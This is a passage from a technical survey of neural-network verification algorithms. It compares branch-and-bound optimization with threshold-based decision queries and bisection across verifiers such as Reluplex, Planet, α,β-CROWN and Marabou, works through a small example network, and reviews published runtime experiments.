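Bunel and colleagues minimize the output. Converted to maximization, their algorithm keeps a list of open parts, which at first contains only the whole problem, and an incumbent, which starts at minus infinity. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an open part and remove it from the list.
2. Split it into smaller parts.
3. For each new part, compute the network's output at some input in the part, and an upper bound on the output over the whole part.
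4. If the output is higher than the incumbent, make it the new incumbent and discard every open part whose bound is no higher.
5. Add the new part to the list if its bound exceeds the incumbent.
6. Take the highest bound on the list as the upper bound on M, and stop if it is within ε of the incumbent.

If the list becomes empty, the incumbent is M, because no discarded part can contain a higher output.

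To answer a decision query, the search starts with the incumbent set to t and stops with "yes" as soon as it finds an output above t. If the list becomes empty first, the answer is "no". The tolerance ε must be zero, because otherwise the search could stop while an open part still has a bound slightly above t, leaving the query undecided.

Bunel and colleagues add that a yes-or-no search can test whether the relaxation of each part has any solution beyond the threshold, instead of computing a bound. The search then has no bounds to help it choose which part to examine next.

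The algorithm can split a region by dividing its box of inputs into smaller boxes or by fixing the phase of one more neuron. In tests by Bunel and colleagues, splitting the input box worked very well on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, but poorly on image classifiers, which have hundreds. Splitting on neurons always ends, because a linear program gives the exact maximum once every phase is fixed.

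### The small network

Relaxing the whole region of the small network gives the bound 5/6, at x = 2/3, and running the network there gives the incumbent 2/3. (The published algorithm splits the whole problem before computing any bound, but bounding it first can make the split unnecessary.) Since 5/6 exceeds 2/3, the search splits h₁ into its two phases. In the active phase, h₁ = x, so the relaxed output is x − max(0, 3x − 2), which is at most 2/3. In the inactive phase, h₁ = 0 and the bound is 0. Neither bound exceeds the incumbent, so the search ends with M = 2/3 after computing three bounds, one for the whole region and one for each phase.

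The work for a decision query depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Answer | Proof | Parts bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| t < 2/3 | yes | the witness x = 2/3 | 1 |
| 2/3 ≤ t < 5/6 | no | the bounds 2/3 and 0 after the split | 3 |
| t ≥ 5/6 | no | the bound 5/6 | 1 |

The number of parts also depends on which neuron is split first. If the optimization splits h₂ first and keeps the original limits on h₁'s input, both new parts still have the bound 5/6, and each needs a split on h₁, which makes seven parts in total. If the verifier instead recomputes the limits on x after the first split, they become [2/3, 1] in one part and [−1, 2/3] in the other. This tightens the relaxation of h₁, so both bounds fall to 2/3 and three parts are again enough.

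Recomputing limits takes time, and Bunel and colleagues found that it does not always help. On the ACAS Xu networks, a method that recomputed every neuron's limits after each split clearly outperformed Planet, which used the same relaxation and kind of split without recomputing. But the recomputing method solved none of the easier problems for an image classifier within 100 seconds.

### Reluplex and Planet as branch and bound

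Reluplex and Planet are decision verifiers developed from logical solvers, and Bunel and colleagues describe both as special cases of branch and bound. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, keeps a value for every variable even when some constraints don't hold. It repairs the linear constraints first and then the ReLU constraints one at a time, which may break linear constraints again. When it has repaired a neuron too often, it splits that neuron into its two phases. In terms of branch and bound, the repairs are a search for a witness, and Reluplex discards a part when the linear constraints alone have no solution.

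*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced the method that Planet uses. A logical solver chooses phases for the neurons, and a linear program tests whether the phases chosen so far still allow a solution. If they don't, Planet identifies which phases contributed to the contradiction and records that combination so that it is never tried again. Reluplex also learns from conflicts, which lets both tools discard more parts than the basic algorithm.

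Planet has no separate search for witnesses, so it finds one only after it has fixed every phase. This may explain why, in tests by Bunel and colleagues, it found none of the existing counterexamples in the ACAS Xu problems within two hours.

The two verifiers also use different relaxations. For an unstable neuron with input s between l and u, Reluplex only requires the output h to be at least 0, at least s and at most u. Planet replaces the last condition with

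h ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l),

which leaves a triangle of possible values. This is the same relaxation that results from dropping the whole-number restriction in the big-M encoding. On the small network, Reluplex's conditions give the bound 1 and Planet's give 5/6. At t = 0.9, Planet's relaxation therefore proves the "no" immediately, while Reluplex's requires a split.

If such a solver runs a linear search, raising the threshold after each witness, the conflicts it has already recorded remain valid, because a combination of phases that cannot produce an output above t also cannot produce one above a higher threshold.

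### How many parts each query needs

A decision query provably needs no more splits than an optimization when two conditions hold. First, a part's bound and the way it is split depend only on the part, not on the threshold or the incumbent. Second, a part's bound is never higher than that of the part it came from, which a verifier can ensure by keeping the lower of the two. All searches then work through the same tree of possible parts and differ only in how much of it they examine.

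U(P) denotes the bound of part P. If t ≥ M, a decision search never finds an output above t, so it splits exactly the parts with U(P) > t, regardless of the order in which it visits them.

Suppose an optimization stops with a gap of at most ε. The search has either discarded each unsplit part of the tree because its bound did not exceed the incumbent, or left it open with a bound of at most the incumbent plus ε. The incumbent is at most M, so every unsplit part has a bound of at most M + ε, and so do all the parts that further splitting would create. The search has therefore split every part with U(P) > M + ε.

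If t ≥ M + ε, every part the decision search splits has a bound above M + ε, so the optimization splits it too. Proving that the answer is "no" therefore never takes more splits than the optimization does, even if the optimization finds the best input at the start.

This advantage shrinks as t approaches M. At t = M, the decision search must split every part with a bound above M. An exact optimization that always picks the open part with the highest bound splits the same parts, and possibly a few whose bound is exactly M. Proving a "no" for a threshold just above M can therefore take nearly as many splits as finding M.

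For thresholds between M and M + ε, the decision query can need more splits than the optimization. With ε = 1/5, the optimization of the small network stops without a split because the gap between 5/6 and 2/3 is only 1/6, but the decision query at t = 3/4 still needs one.

When the answer is "yes", the number of splits depends on how soon the search finds a witness. If the yes-or-no search examines parts in the same order as the optimization and tries the same inputs, it stops no later than when the optimization's incumbent passes t. It may take longer if it examines the parts in a different order.

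An experiment by Bunel and colleagues fits this analysis. They trained small networks to tell odd digits from even ones and asked whether the score for "odd" could exceed the score for "even" by more than a chosen amount. They varied this threshold and found that the problems were easy when it was far from the optimum on either side and much harder when it was close. The data set had only 27 networks, and the running times of the MILP solver they tested did not follow the pattern consistently.

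The time per part varies widely between methods, so the number of parts is an unreliable guide to total time. On 20 of the ACAS Xu problems, Planet took an average of 0.0015 seconds per part, Reluplex 0.30 seconds, and the three methods by Bunel and colleagues between 1.69 and 2.11 seconds. Yet their best method solved 98.4% of all 188 problems within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. The tighter bounds and better choice of splits saved more time than they took, although a faster linear-programming solver also helped the newer methods.

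### When the threshold tightens the bounds

The proof assumes that bounds do not depend on the threshold, but some verifiers use the threshold to tighten them. Ehlers adds the condition that a counterexample must satisfy, such as f ≥ t, to the linear program for the whole network. He then minimizes and maximizes each neuron's value under this condition. The new bounds give a tighter relaxation, which may tighten the bounds further, so he repeats the process.

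As the previous section showed, adding f ≥ 3/4 on the small network confines x to [1/2, 7/10], which fixes h₁ as active and lowers the bound to 2/3. The same method works for every threshold t from 2/3 up to 5/6. The relaxation allows an output of at least t only if x ≥ 2t − 1. Since t ≥ 2/3, this means x ≥ 1/3, so h₁ must be active. These thresholds, including t = M, therefore no longer require a split, so a "no" for a threshold close to M does not always require a large search.

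An optimizer can use its incumbent in the same way. With an incumbent of 2/3, it also needs no split, but a lower incumbent helps less. Suppose the best input so far is x = 0.4, with output 0.4. The condition f ≥ 0.4 confines x to [−0.2, 0.84], so h₁ remains unstable, but the tighter relaxation lowers the bound from 5/6 to 0.7. A second round raises the lower limit on x to about 0.295, which fixes h₁ as active and lowers the bound to 2/3.

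When the answer is "no", the threshold t is at least as high as any incumbent, so it tightens the bounds at least as much. When the answer is "yes", t is below M, and an optimizer with a good incumbent may have the stronger condition. The bounds also affect which neuron many verifiers split. Two searches with different thresholds may therefore explore different trees, so the proof no longer guarantees that the decision query needs fewer splits.

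This kind of tightening also takes more computation per part. Without a condition on the output, a verifier can bound the neurons in a single pass from the first layer to the last. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) explains that an output condition makes the limits on early neurons depend on those on later ones, so the verifier has to make repeated passes through the network. Limits computed with f ≥ t remain valid for higher thresholds but not for lower ones, so a user who lowers the threshold after a "no" has to recompute some of them.

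### Bounding many parts at once

Solving a linear program for every part is slow on a large network and hard to speed up on a graphics processor (GPU), which performs many simple calculations in parallel. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2021 competition, instead uses *bound propagation*, which replaces each unstable neuron with a straight line above or below its true output. It then works backwards through the network, substituting one layer at a time, until the bound is a linear function of the inputs.

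In the small network, maximizing f requires a line above h₁, which is (x + 1)/2, and a line below h₂. Any line α(3x − 2) with α between 0 and 1 lies below h₂, so

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(3x − 2).

With α = 0, the right-hand side is at most 1 on the region. With α = 1/6, the x terms cancel and the bound is 5/6, the same as the linear program's. Every permitted α gives a correct bound, so the verifier can improve α with a few gradient steps and stop at any time.

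*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the additional parameters that splits need. Suppose the search fixes h₂ as active, which means x ≥ 2/3 and h₂ = 3x − 2. The upper bound on the output is then (x + 1)/2 − (3x − 2), which reaches 5 at x = −1, an input that the split excludes. Adding β(3x − 2), with β ≥ 0, keeps the bound correct because 3x − 2 is never negative when x ≥ 2/3. Setting β = 5/6 lowers the bound from 5 to 5/6.

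These parameters can also show that a part contains no inputs. If h₁ is inactive and h₂ is active, x would have to be both at most 0 and at least 2/3, which is impossible. Suitable parameter values then lower the bound without limit, so the search can discard the part. Earlier forms of bound propagation could not detect such contradictions and needed a linear-programming solver to guarantee completeness.

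Wang and colleagues used 100 problems for an image classifier to compare their verifier with an older one that had the same splitting rule but solved linear programs. Their verifier averaged 226 seconds and about 510,000 branches per problem, while the older one averaged 2,368 seconds and about 1,000 branches. With a limit of one hour, their verifier timed out on 6% of the problems, compared with 36% for the older one. The older verifier's figures come from its own authors, so different hardware may account for part of the gap.

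*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier handles a decision query by splitting the input box. The verifier takes a batch of boxes from a stack, computes bounds for all of them at once, discards those on which the property holds, and puts the halves of the others back on the stack. A GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at the same time. The threshold is always zero, so to prove that f stays below t, the user asks whether t − f is positive everywhere.

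A fixed threshold suits this kind of parallel work because the verifier can check each box without the results from the others. In an optimization, one box in a batch may produce an incumbent that rules out many of the others, but only after the GPU has bounded them.

The linear bounds can also tighten the limits on the inputs with little extra work. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) does this using linear constraints that bound propagation already produces. On the small network, α = 0 gives f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, so an output of at least 3/4 requires x ≥ 1/2. With α = 1, the bound is f(x) ≤ 5/2 − 5x/2, which requires x ≤ 7/10. The linear program gave the same limits.

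Wang and colleagues note that a search that stops early still provides a correct bound. In a decision query, every discarded part has a bound of at most t, so M is at most the larger of t and the highest bound among the open parts. This bound can still be useful if the query times out. But the search stops refining a part once its bound drops to t, so it is not designed to lower the bound on M below t.

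### Turning α,β-CROWN into an optimizer

Li and colleagues turn the verifier into an optimizer by combining its bounds with outputs from a gradient search. They minimize the output, but this description reverses the directions to maximize it. For each box, bound propagation gives an upper bound on the output. *Projected gradient ascent* then looks for a high output by starting from many inputs, moving each in the direction that raises the output, and moving any that leave the box back to the nearest point in it. The highest output found in any box is the incumbent, and the optimizer discards every box whose upper bound is below it. It then splits the remaining boxes and repeats these steps until it reaches a limit on computation.

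This is the algorithm by Bunel and colleagues with a gradient search in step 3 and a limit on computation instead of a fixed ε. It requires little change to the verifier, which already uses gradient search to look for counterexamples before and during branch and bound. The verifier only checks whether an output violates the property, whereas the optimizer keeps the best output so far and uses it to discard boxes.

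The gradient search does not affect the correctness of the upper bound. If every search in the small network starts below x = 0, where the output is flat, the incumbent remains 0. The optimizer then keeps boxes it could have discarded with an incumbent of 2/3, but it never discards the box that contains the maximum.

The software has separate commands for verifying a property, computing bounds, and minimizing or maximizing an output. Li and colleagues write that the optimization command returns the best value it finds and the input that produces it. When the command maximizes an output, that value is only a lower bound on M. The command for computing bounds gives an upper bound and, by default, refines it by branch and bound for up to 360 seconds.

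### The order of the search

*Best-bound* search picks the open part with the highest bound. *Depth-first* search splits the newest part and continues with one of its halves, which saves memory by keeping the list short. Bunel and colleagues use best-bound order, while α,β-CROWN uses a stack, which makes its search roughly depth-first.

Best-bound order suits optimization because it never splits a part whose bound is below M. Suppose M = 4, the incumbent is 1, and two open parts have bounds 6 and 3. Depth-first search might start with the part whose bound is 3 and split it many times, although that part cannot contain the maximum. The upper bound on M would meanwhile stay at 6. Best-bound search splits the part with bound 6 first, which can lower the upper bound.

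A decision query at t = 4 discards the part with the bound 3 immediately, whichever order the search uses. If the bounds don't depend on the order, a "no" therefore requires the same splits in either order. Depth-first search, however, uses less memory.

When the answer is "yes", the order in which the search explores parts can determine whether it finds a witness before it runs out of time. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) ranks parts by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. The ranking, also used in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025), favours parts whose bounds violate the property by more and parts that result from more splits. Splitting makes the relaxation more accurate, so a violation that remains after more splits is more likely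 to be real.

The formula divides the number of splits by the total number of neurons, which was between 512 and 6,756 in the networks tested. The number of splits therefore probably has little effect on the ranking, which is close to best-bound order. Zhang and colleagues describe the classic algorithm as taking parts in the order they arise, but Bunel and colleagues had already used best-bound order in 2020.

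With a limit of 1,000 seconds, the verifier solved 539 of 690 image-classification problems using the new order and 276 using the first-come order. Zhang and colleagues chose problems that required at least one split, which excluded easy problems on which the order would make no difference. The gains were largest on problems with a counterexample, as expected if a proof needs the same splits in any order.

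They also state that the new order does not make the verifier slower when there is no counterexample. The median speedup was 2.2, but on one problem the new order took about 50 times as long as the old first-come order. That problem may have had a counterexample that the old order happened to reach early. A second version of the method sometimes picks a lower-ranked part at random, to avoid spending too long in one area of the tree. In a single run, it solved 510 problems, including 11 that the first version had not solved.

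## Runtime comparisons on the same problems

One decision query often needs no more splits than one optimization, but finding M by bisection takes many decision queries, so runtime tests are needed to show whether they take longer in total than a single optimization. Strong and colleagues ran the most direct test. They built two optimizers from Marabou, a decision verifier that implements the Reluplex algorithm. *MarabouBin* bisects by calling the verifier repeatedly, and *MarabouOpt* changes the verifier's search to look for the maximum. They also ran MIPVerify, which encodes the network as a MILP and gives the solver an objective.

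### How MarabouOpt changes Reluplex

For each part of its search, Reluplex solves a linear program without an objective, so the solver can return any solution that satisfies the linear constraints. MarabouOpt instead maximizes the network's output, which gives an upper bound on the output in that part. If the bound is below the incumbent, the highest output found so far, MarabouOpt discards the part. Otherwise, it checks whether the solution also satisfies every ReLU constraint. If so, the network can produce that output, which becomes the new incumbent if it is higher. If not, MarabouOpt splits the part on another neuron.

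On the small network, Reluplex's relaxation gives a bound of 1, reached for example at x = 2/3 with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. The true value of h₁ at that x is 2/3, so this solution violates a ReLU constraint and the search splits on h₁. In the active phase, the linear program gives 2/3 at x = 2/3. This solution satisfies both ReLU constraints, so 2/3 becomes the new incumbent. In the inactive phase, the bound is 0, which is below the incumbent, so the search ends with M = 2/3 after three linear programs.

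In the published pseudocode, the incumbent rises only when the network's output at some input equals the bound for that input's part. The first linear program had already led to x = 2/3, and recording the network's output there would have set the incumbent to 2/3 before any split. On a larger network, a search that ignores such outputs may run for a long time without an incumbent, and until it has one, it cannot discard any part for having a low bound.

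A smallest-perturbation problem minimizes the distance from the starting input. Linear programs give lower bounds on this distance, and MarabouOpt uses them to discard parts of the search space that cannot contain a smaller perturbation than the best one found so far.

MarabouBin leaves the search unchanged and bisects until the gap is below 10⁻⁴. All three programs first tighten the bounds on each neuron by solving many small problems. MIPVerify and MarabouOpt could spend up to one second on each small problem, and MarabouBin up to half a second. Strong and colleagues chose these time limits by trying several values on some of the test problems.

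### 785 problems, two hours each

The test had four sets of problems, two of which ask for the largest output and two for the smallest perturbation.

- The 180 ACAS Xu output problems use 45 networks and four input regions. The objective is the difference between two of the network's outputs.
- The 180 TaxiNet output problems use three networks, with 32, 64 and 128 ReLU neurons, that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from an image of 16 by 8 pixels. The objective is the estimated distance from the centre line.
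- The 225 ACAS Xu perturbation problems ask how little one of the five inputs has to move from the centre of its range to produce an undesired output.
- The 200 MNIST perturbation problems use four classifiers of handwritten digits, with between 100 and 800 ReLU neurons. They ask for the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label, and every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by up to 0.05.

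Each run had one processor, 8 gigabytes of memory and two hours of processor time. The table shows how many problems each program solved.

| Problems | Total | MIPVerify | MarabouBin | MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST perturbation | 200 | 61 | 29 | 14 |
| ACAS Xu perturbation | 225 | 138 | 123 | 174 |
| TaxiNet output | 180 | 180 | 120 | 126 |
| ACAS Xu output | 180 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| All | 785 | 469 | 354 | 411 |

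MarabouOpt solved more problems than MarabouBin in three of the four sets. Strong and colleagues conclude that building optimization into the search is more effective overall. They had expected this because bisection makes "many expensive and overlapping calls" to the verifier.

Between them, the programs solved 522 of the problems. MIPVerify alone solved 86 of them, MarabouOpt alone 36, and MarabouBin alone 3. These figures and the totals in the table imply that MarabouOpt solved 82 problems that MarabouBin, which uses bisection, did not, while MarabouBin solved 25 that MarabouOpt did not.

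The differences between the two optimizers are at least as large. MIPVerify solved every TaxiNet problem, in an average of 17.5 seconds, while MarabouOpt left 54 unsolved. On the ACAS Xu output problems, MIPVerify took an average of 13 seconds on the 90 it solved and ran out of time on the other 90. MarabouOpt averaged 638 seconds but solved seven more. On MNIST, one optimizer came first and the other last, with bisection between them, so whether a program optimizes or bisects cannot explain the order.

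### Comparing times when the solved problems differ

Strong and colleagues report total times only for the problems that each program solved, so the totals do not show which program is faster. On MNIST, MarabouOpt took 13,209 seconds to solve 14 problems, and MarabouBin took 53,301 seconds to solve 29. The averages, 944 and 1,838 seconds, also cover different problems, and a program that solves only the easiest ones will have a low average.

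One remedy is to count each unsolved problem as two hours. This understates the true times, which are unknown, but it compares both programs on the same problems.

| Problems | MarabouBin, average when solved | MarabouOpt, average when solved | MarabouBin, total with timeouts | MarabouOpt, total with timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST perturbation | 1,838 s | 944 s | 357 h | 376 h |
| ACAS Xu perturbation | 4,103 s | 1,301 s | 344 h | 165 h |
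| TaxiNet output | 169 s | 49 s | 126 h | 110 h |
| ACAS Xu output | 1,310 s | 638 s | 226 h | 183 h |

Counted this way, MarabouOpt takes about half as much time as MarabouBin on the ACAS Xu perturbation problems and 13% to 19% less on the output problems, while bisection is about 5% faster on MNIST. Timeouts make up more than half of each total, so a longer time limit could change these results.

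### Why bisection did better on MNIST

Strong and colleagues call it surprising that bisection was faster on some of the perturbation problems. They do not explain why, but say it deserves further investigation. Part of the reason may be that MarabouBin starts at half the permitted radius to avoid a long query about the full region.

The rest of this explanation is inference. Bisection looks for the smallest perturbation by varying the size of the input region. Its first MNIST query covers changes of up to 0.025 per pixel, and nine queries are enough to locate the smallest radius to within 10⁻⁴ in a range from 0 to 0.05. A smaller region leaves fewer neurons unstable and tightens the limits on the others, which matters because loose limits can grow through these networks' 10 or 20 layers. MarabouOpt starts with the full radius of 0.05 and can shrink the region only after it finds a misclassified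 image, which may take many splits.

The other three sets fit this explanation. In a bisection search for the largest output, only the threshold changes between queries, and every query covers the whole region. MarabouBin won neither of the output sets, and the three problems that only it solved all ask for a smallest perturbation. In the ACAS Xu perturbation problems, a smaller radius narrows the range of only one input out of five, so the region shrinks much less than when the ranges of all 784 pixels narrow. A direct test would be to start MarabouOpt with a misclassified image from a fast attack, so that it could also search a smaller region. If the explanation is right, most of bisection's lead should disappear.

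### Repeated preparation

Bisection's poor result on the ACAS Xu perturbation problems may be due in large part to the work done before each search. Many of these problems took MarabouOpt about 900 seconds. Strong and colleagues explain that it solved them quickly once it had tightened the limits on the neurons, so nearly all of that time went into preparation. This is plausible for a network with 300 neurons, since Marabou tightens a lower and an upper limit on both the input and the output of each neuron. That means solving up to 1,200 small problems, each taking up to a second.

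MarabouBin treats the verifier as a black box, so it presumably repeats this preparation for every query. At half a second per small problem, one round might take about 450 seconds, and nine rounds would take 4,050 seconds, more than half of the two hours. The actual number of queries depends on the width of each input's range, but the estimate is close to MarabouBin's average of 4,103 seconds on the problems it solved.

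If this is right, the test partly measures how inefficient this particular bisection is. For output problems, the limits on the neurons depend on the region, not the threshold, so a program could compute them once and use them for every query. For perturbation problems, limits computed for a large radius remain valid for a smaller one, though they are looser than necessary. MarabouBin also only halves its interval with each answer. The bisection over radii in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* narrows its interval further after a "yes", because it lowers the upper limit to the actual distance of the counterexample.

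### Gradient attacks and the true maximum

Strong and colleagues also used the exact maxima to check how close three fast approximate methods come to them on the output problems. The *fast gradient sign method* uses the gradient to pick a direction in which the output rises, then takes one step that way to the edge of the region. Projected gradient ascent takes many smaller steps. *L-BFGS* also estimates how the gradient changes and uses this to choose better steps.

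The median times were 0.13, 0.19 and 0.35 seconds. L-BFGS came closest to the true maxima, and many of its results were nearly exact. On some problems, however, the attacks fell well short of the true maximum. L-BFGS also took up to 5,893 seconds on a few problems, which Strong and colleagues attributed to a fault in their implementation.

An attack can often prove a "yes" within a second, but its output doesn't show whether M is slightly or much higher. The comparison also covers only problems that at least one exact program solved, and the gaps could be different on harder ones.

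### Sherlock against bisection with Reluplex

In an earlier test, from 2017, Dutta and colleagues also used bisection as the baseline. They compared Sherlock, which searches upwards and improves each witness by local search, with a program that bisects using Reluplex. Both programs had to bound a network's largest and smallest outputs.

The first part of the test used 1,400 random networks, 100 for each of 14 combinations of size and density, with every input between −1 and 1 and a limit of 20 minutes. Sherlock solved 953 networks and Reluplex solved 337, including ten that Sherlock did not solve. The results varied among the combinations.

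| Inputs | Hidden layers × neurons | Non-zero weights | Sherlock: solved, average time | Reluplex: solved, average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10 | 50% | 100, 0.47 s | 66, 2.5 s |
| 4 | 5 × 10 | 50% | 100, 4.6 s | 53, 207.5 s |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 5% | 100, 0.01 s | 3, 1.65 s |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 80% | 44, 167 s | 0 |
| 10 | 2 × 10 | 50% | 99, 1.65 s | 86, 42.1 s |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

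The second part used six networks trained to imitate known functions of two inputs, with a one-hour time limit. On a network with 100 neurons, Sherlock took 1.9 seconds and Reluplex took 1 minute 55 seconds. With 200 neurons, the times were 2.4 seconds and almost 14 minutes. Reluplex timed out on the other four networks, which had between 500 and 1,500 neurons. Sherlock solved two of these in under 20 seconds and the other two in eight to ten minutes.

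Sherlock worked to a tolerance of 10⁻³ and the bisection to 10⁻². Bisection would need three or four more queries at each end of the range to match Sherlock's precision, so the difference in tolerance favours bisection and can't explain why Sherlock was faster.

A more serious problem is that many of the Reluplex runs stopped before the time limit because the solver reported an error, according to Dutta and colleagues. This looks like what happened in the third row of the table. Reluplex solved only 3 of 100 very sparse networks, but the slowest of the three took 1.89 seconds, so the other 97 probably didn't all need more than 20 minutes. Reluplex was then a proof of concept, and its counts reflect its errors as well as its speed.

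The test also provides little evidence about how decision queries compare with optimization, because Sherlock uses decision queries too, which it gives to Gurobi without an objective. The two programs differ in how they choose thresholds, in their use of local search and in the solver that answers the queries, and the test doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Dutta and colleagues justify their method by arguing that a single MILP with an objective can take too long, but they did not run one for comparison.

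### Comparisons since 2021

The speeds in both tests are out of date. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that has changed a great deal since the MarabouOpt experiment. One pass that tightens bounds before the search became about 60 times as fast, and changes to the linear-programming engine more than halved its running time. Marabou 2.0 also tightens bounds at every step of the search with a method that the version used for MarabouOpt lacked.

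The verifier also no longer uses the Reluplex procedure by default. Its replacement, DeepSoI, adds up how far the current values violate the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce this "sum of infeasibilities" (SoI) to zero, which yields a witness. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) compares the two procedures on 990 decision queries. Reluplex solved 263 and DeepSoI solved 730, in nearly the same total time on solved problems. Changing the procedure thus almost tripled the number of solved problems, whereas MarabouOpt solved 16% more than MarabouBin. These two comparisons used different problems, so comparing them is rough, but the choice of solving procedure seems to matter far more than the choice between bisection and integrated optimization.

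Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of MarabouOpt and MarabouBin with a newer version of Marabou, and either could turn out to be faster. Bisection would benefit from the new DeepSoI procedure without any changes, because it only needs yes-or-no answers. MarabouOpt would need more work, since DeepSoI's linear programs already have an objective, the sum of violations, and an optimizer would also have to bound the network's output.

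The closest later test is in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024), which introduces an optimizer called VHAGaR. It considers all possible images, not just those close to a given image. For a given kind of disturbance, such as a change in brightness, it looks for the image that the network classifies most confidently among those whose label the disturbance can change to a chosen wrong one. Any image with a higher confidence is safe from that disturbance. VHAGaR puts two copies of the network, one for the original image and one for the disturbed image, into a single MILP with an objective. The baseline is Marabou with binary search, and both had three hours per problem.

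VHAGaR was 130.6 times as fast as bisection on average, but this ratio depends on the three-hour time limit, because most of the bisections used all or nearly all of it. The bounds are more informative. VHAGaR's lower and upper bounds differed on average by 1.9% of the highest confidence that any image can reach, and bisection's differed by 154.7%. Bisection's average upper bound was at least 114% of that confidence for every network and disturbance. No image can exceed 100%, so in most cases bisection proved no useful upper bound.

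VHAGaR also has two aids that bisection lacked. It adds constraints that relate neurons in one copy of the network to those in the other, and it starts from images found by an attack. Without either aid, it was 78.6 times slower on a smaller set of problems. The plain MILP was still faster than bisection on one problem that both parts of the evaluation cover, a small change in brightness on a network with 100 neurons. It found the exact value in an average of 35 minutes, against 9 with the aids. Bisection averaged 141 minutes and ended with bounds of 15% and 154%.

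Two figures in the results can't both be right if they are averages over the same problems. For small patches at the centre of the image, on one of the larger digit classifiers, bisection's average lower bound is 24%, which is higher than VHAGaR's average upper bound of 13%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the overall result, but it is a reason not to rely on single rows.

### Separating the question from the solver

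VHAGaR's MILPs ran on Gurobi, while the bisections ran on Marabou. Like the Sherlock test, this test therefore compares two solvers as well as two forms of question. Comparing MarabouOpt with MarabouBin is fairer because they share most of their code, though they differ in preparation and stopping rule.

All these tests measure the time taken to find M. Strong and colleagues report times for whole bisections, but a user with a single threshold needs only one of the queries in a bisection. Dividing MarabouBin's average time on MNIST by nine queries gives about 200 seconds per query, but queries close to the optimum are usually harder, so a threshold far from it might take much less time.

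*ZoPE* (Strong, Katz and colleagues, 2021) compares an optimizer with decision verifiers on questions that have a fixed threshold. The optimizer, also called ZoPE, is for networks with few inputs. It splits the input box and bounds the output over each piece with a *zonotope*, a symmetric polytope that is easy to pass through a network. The paper tests it against the verifiers Marabou, nnenum and ERAN on four ACAS Xu properties, with one processor core and a limit of 300 seconds. ZoPE was about 25 times as fast as the best verifier on the first property and competitive on the other three.

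So an optimizer can answer a yes-or-no question faster than programs designed for such questions, probably because of its bounding method. For the first property, ZoPE has to maximize a linear function, and a short formula gives that maximum over a zonotope. For the other three, it sometimes has to solve a linear program for a piece, and it loses its speed advantage on those properties. Some competitors may also have been at a disadvantage, since ERAN's settings were meant for several cores and it sometimes reported failure before the time limit.

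To isolate the effect of the question's form on runtime, a test would have to keep the solver, the encoding and the limits on the neurons the same. A MILP solver is well suited to such a test because it could maximize a network's output once, then bisect with the same constraints and no objective, and finally answer single decision queries at thresholds ever closer to M, with each query timed separately. None of the comparisons described here includes such a test.

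## Experiments on cheaper repeated queries and cheaper optimization

The queries in a bisection all concern the same network and often the same region, but a program such as MarabouBin starts each search from scratch, so it may repeatedly refute the same combinations of neuron phases. An optimizer avoids this repetition by running a single search, but it can spend most of its time closing the last part of the optimality gap. Recent experiments test ways to reduce both the repeated work and the time spent closing the gap.

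### Which results carry over to the next query

A *conflict* is a combination of phases for which no input in the region gives an output the query asks about. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues save the conflicts that a branch-and-bound verifier finds and reuse them in later queries on the same network. This is safe if the later query is stricter, meaning that its input region and its set of target outputs are contained in those of the earlier query. Any input that satisfied the stricter query with the phases of a saved conflict would also satisfy the earlier query with those phases, which the verifier has already proved impossible.

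When queries test different radii around one input, a smaller radius is stricter, so conflicts from larger radii can be reused at smaller ones. A higher output threshold is also stricter, so conflicts from lower thresholds can be reused at higher ones, as in the linear search described earlier.

In the small network, "h₁ inactive" is a conflict at t = 1/2 because the output is then at most 0. It is still a conflict at t = 3/4, where "h₁ active" is also a conflict because the output in that phase never exceeds 2/3. Together, they prove the "no" at 3/4. The next threshold in the bisection is 5/8. If the verifier kept both conflicts, it would immediately answer "no", which is wrong because x = 2/3 gives an output of 2/3, above 5/8.

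In a bisection for M, each query can reuse the conflicts from all earlier "yes" answers, whose thresholds were lower, but not those from earlier "no" answers, whose thresholds were higher. The same is true of a search over radii, since finding a failure moves the search to smaller ones. This limits the savings, because a "no" requires the verifier to refute every combination of phases and so produces the most complete set of conflicts, while a "yes" may come after only a few conflicts. Upward search benefits more from conflict reuse than bisection does, because its thresholds only rise.

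A verifier could partly avoid this limit by saving the bound it proved along with each conflict, whereas Elsaleh and colleagues save only the phases. In the example, it would save 0 for "h₁ inactive" and 2/3 for "h₁ active". The first conflict would still be usable at 5/8, and both would be usable at 11/16.

### Three tests of conflict reuse

Elsaleh and colleagues added their method to Marabou. A separate logical solver stores the conflicts and compares them with the phases chosen so far. If these phases include a whole conflict, the verifier discards the current part of the search. If they include all but one phase of a conflict, the remaining neuron must take the opposite phase. For example, "h₁ inactive and h₂ active" is impossible in the small network, so once the search fixes h₂ as active, h₁ must be active too.

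In the main test, the verifier searched for the largest safe radius around each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits, to a precision of 0.001. Reusing conflicts reduced the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of images solved from 160 to 185, leaving 815 unsolved. The verifier recorded an average of 107.4 conflicts per image but used them to discard a part or fix a phase only 8.2 times per image on average.

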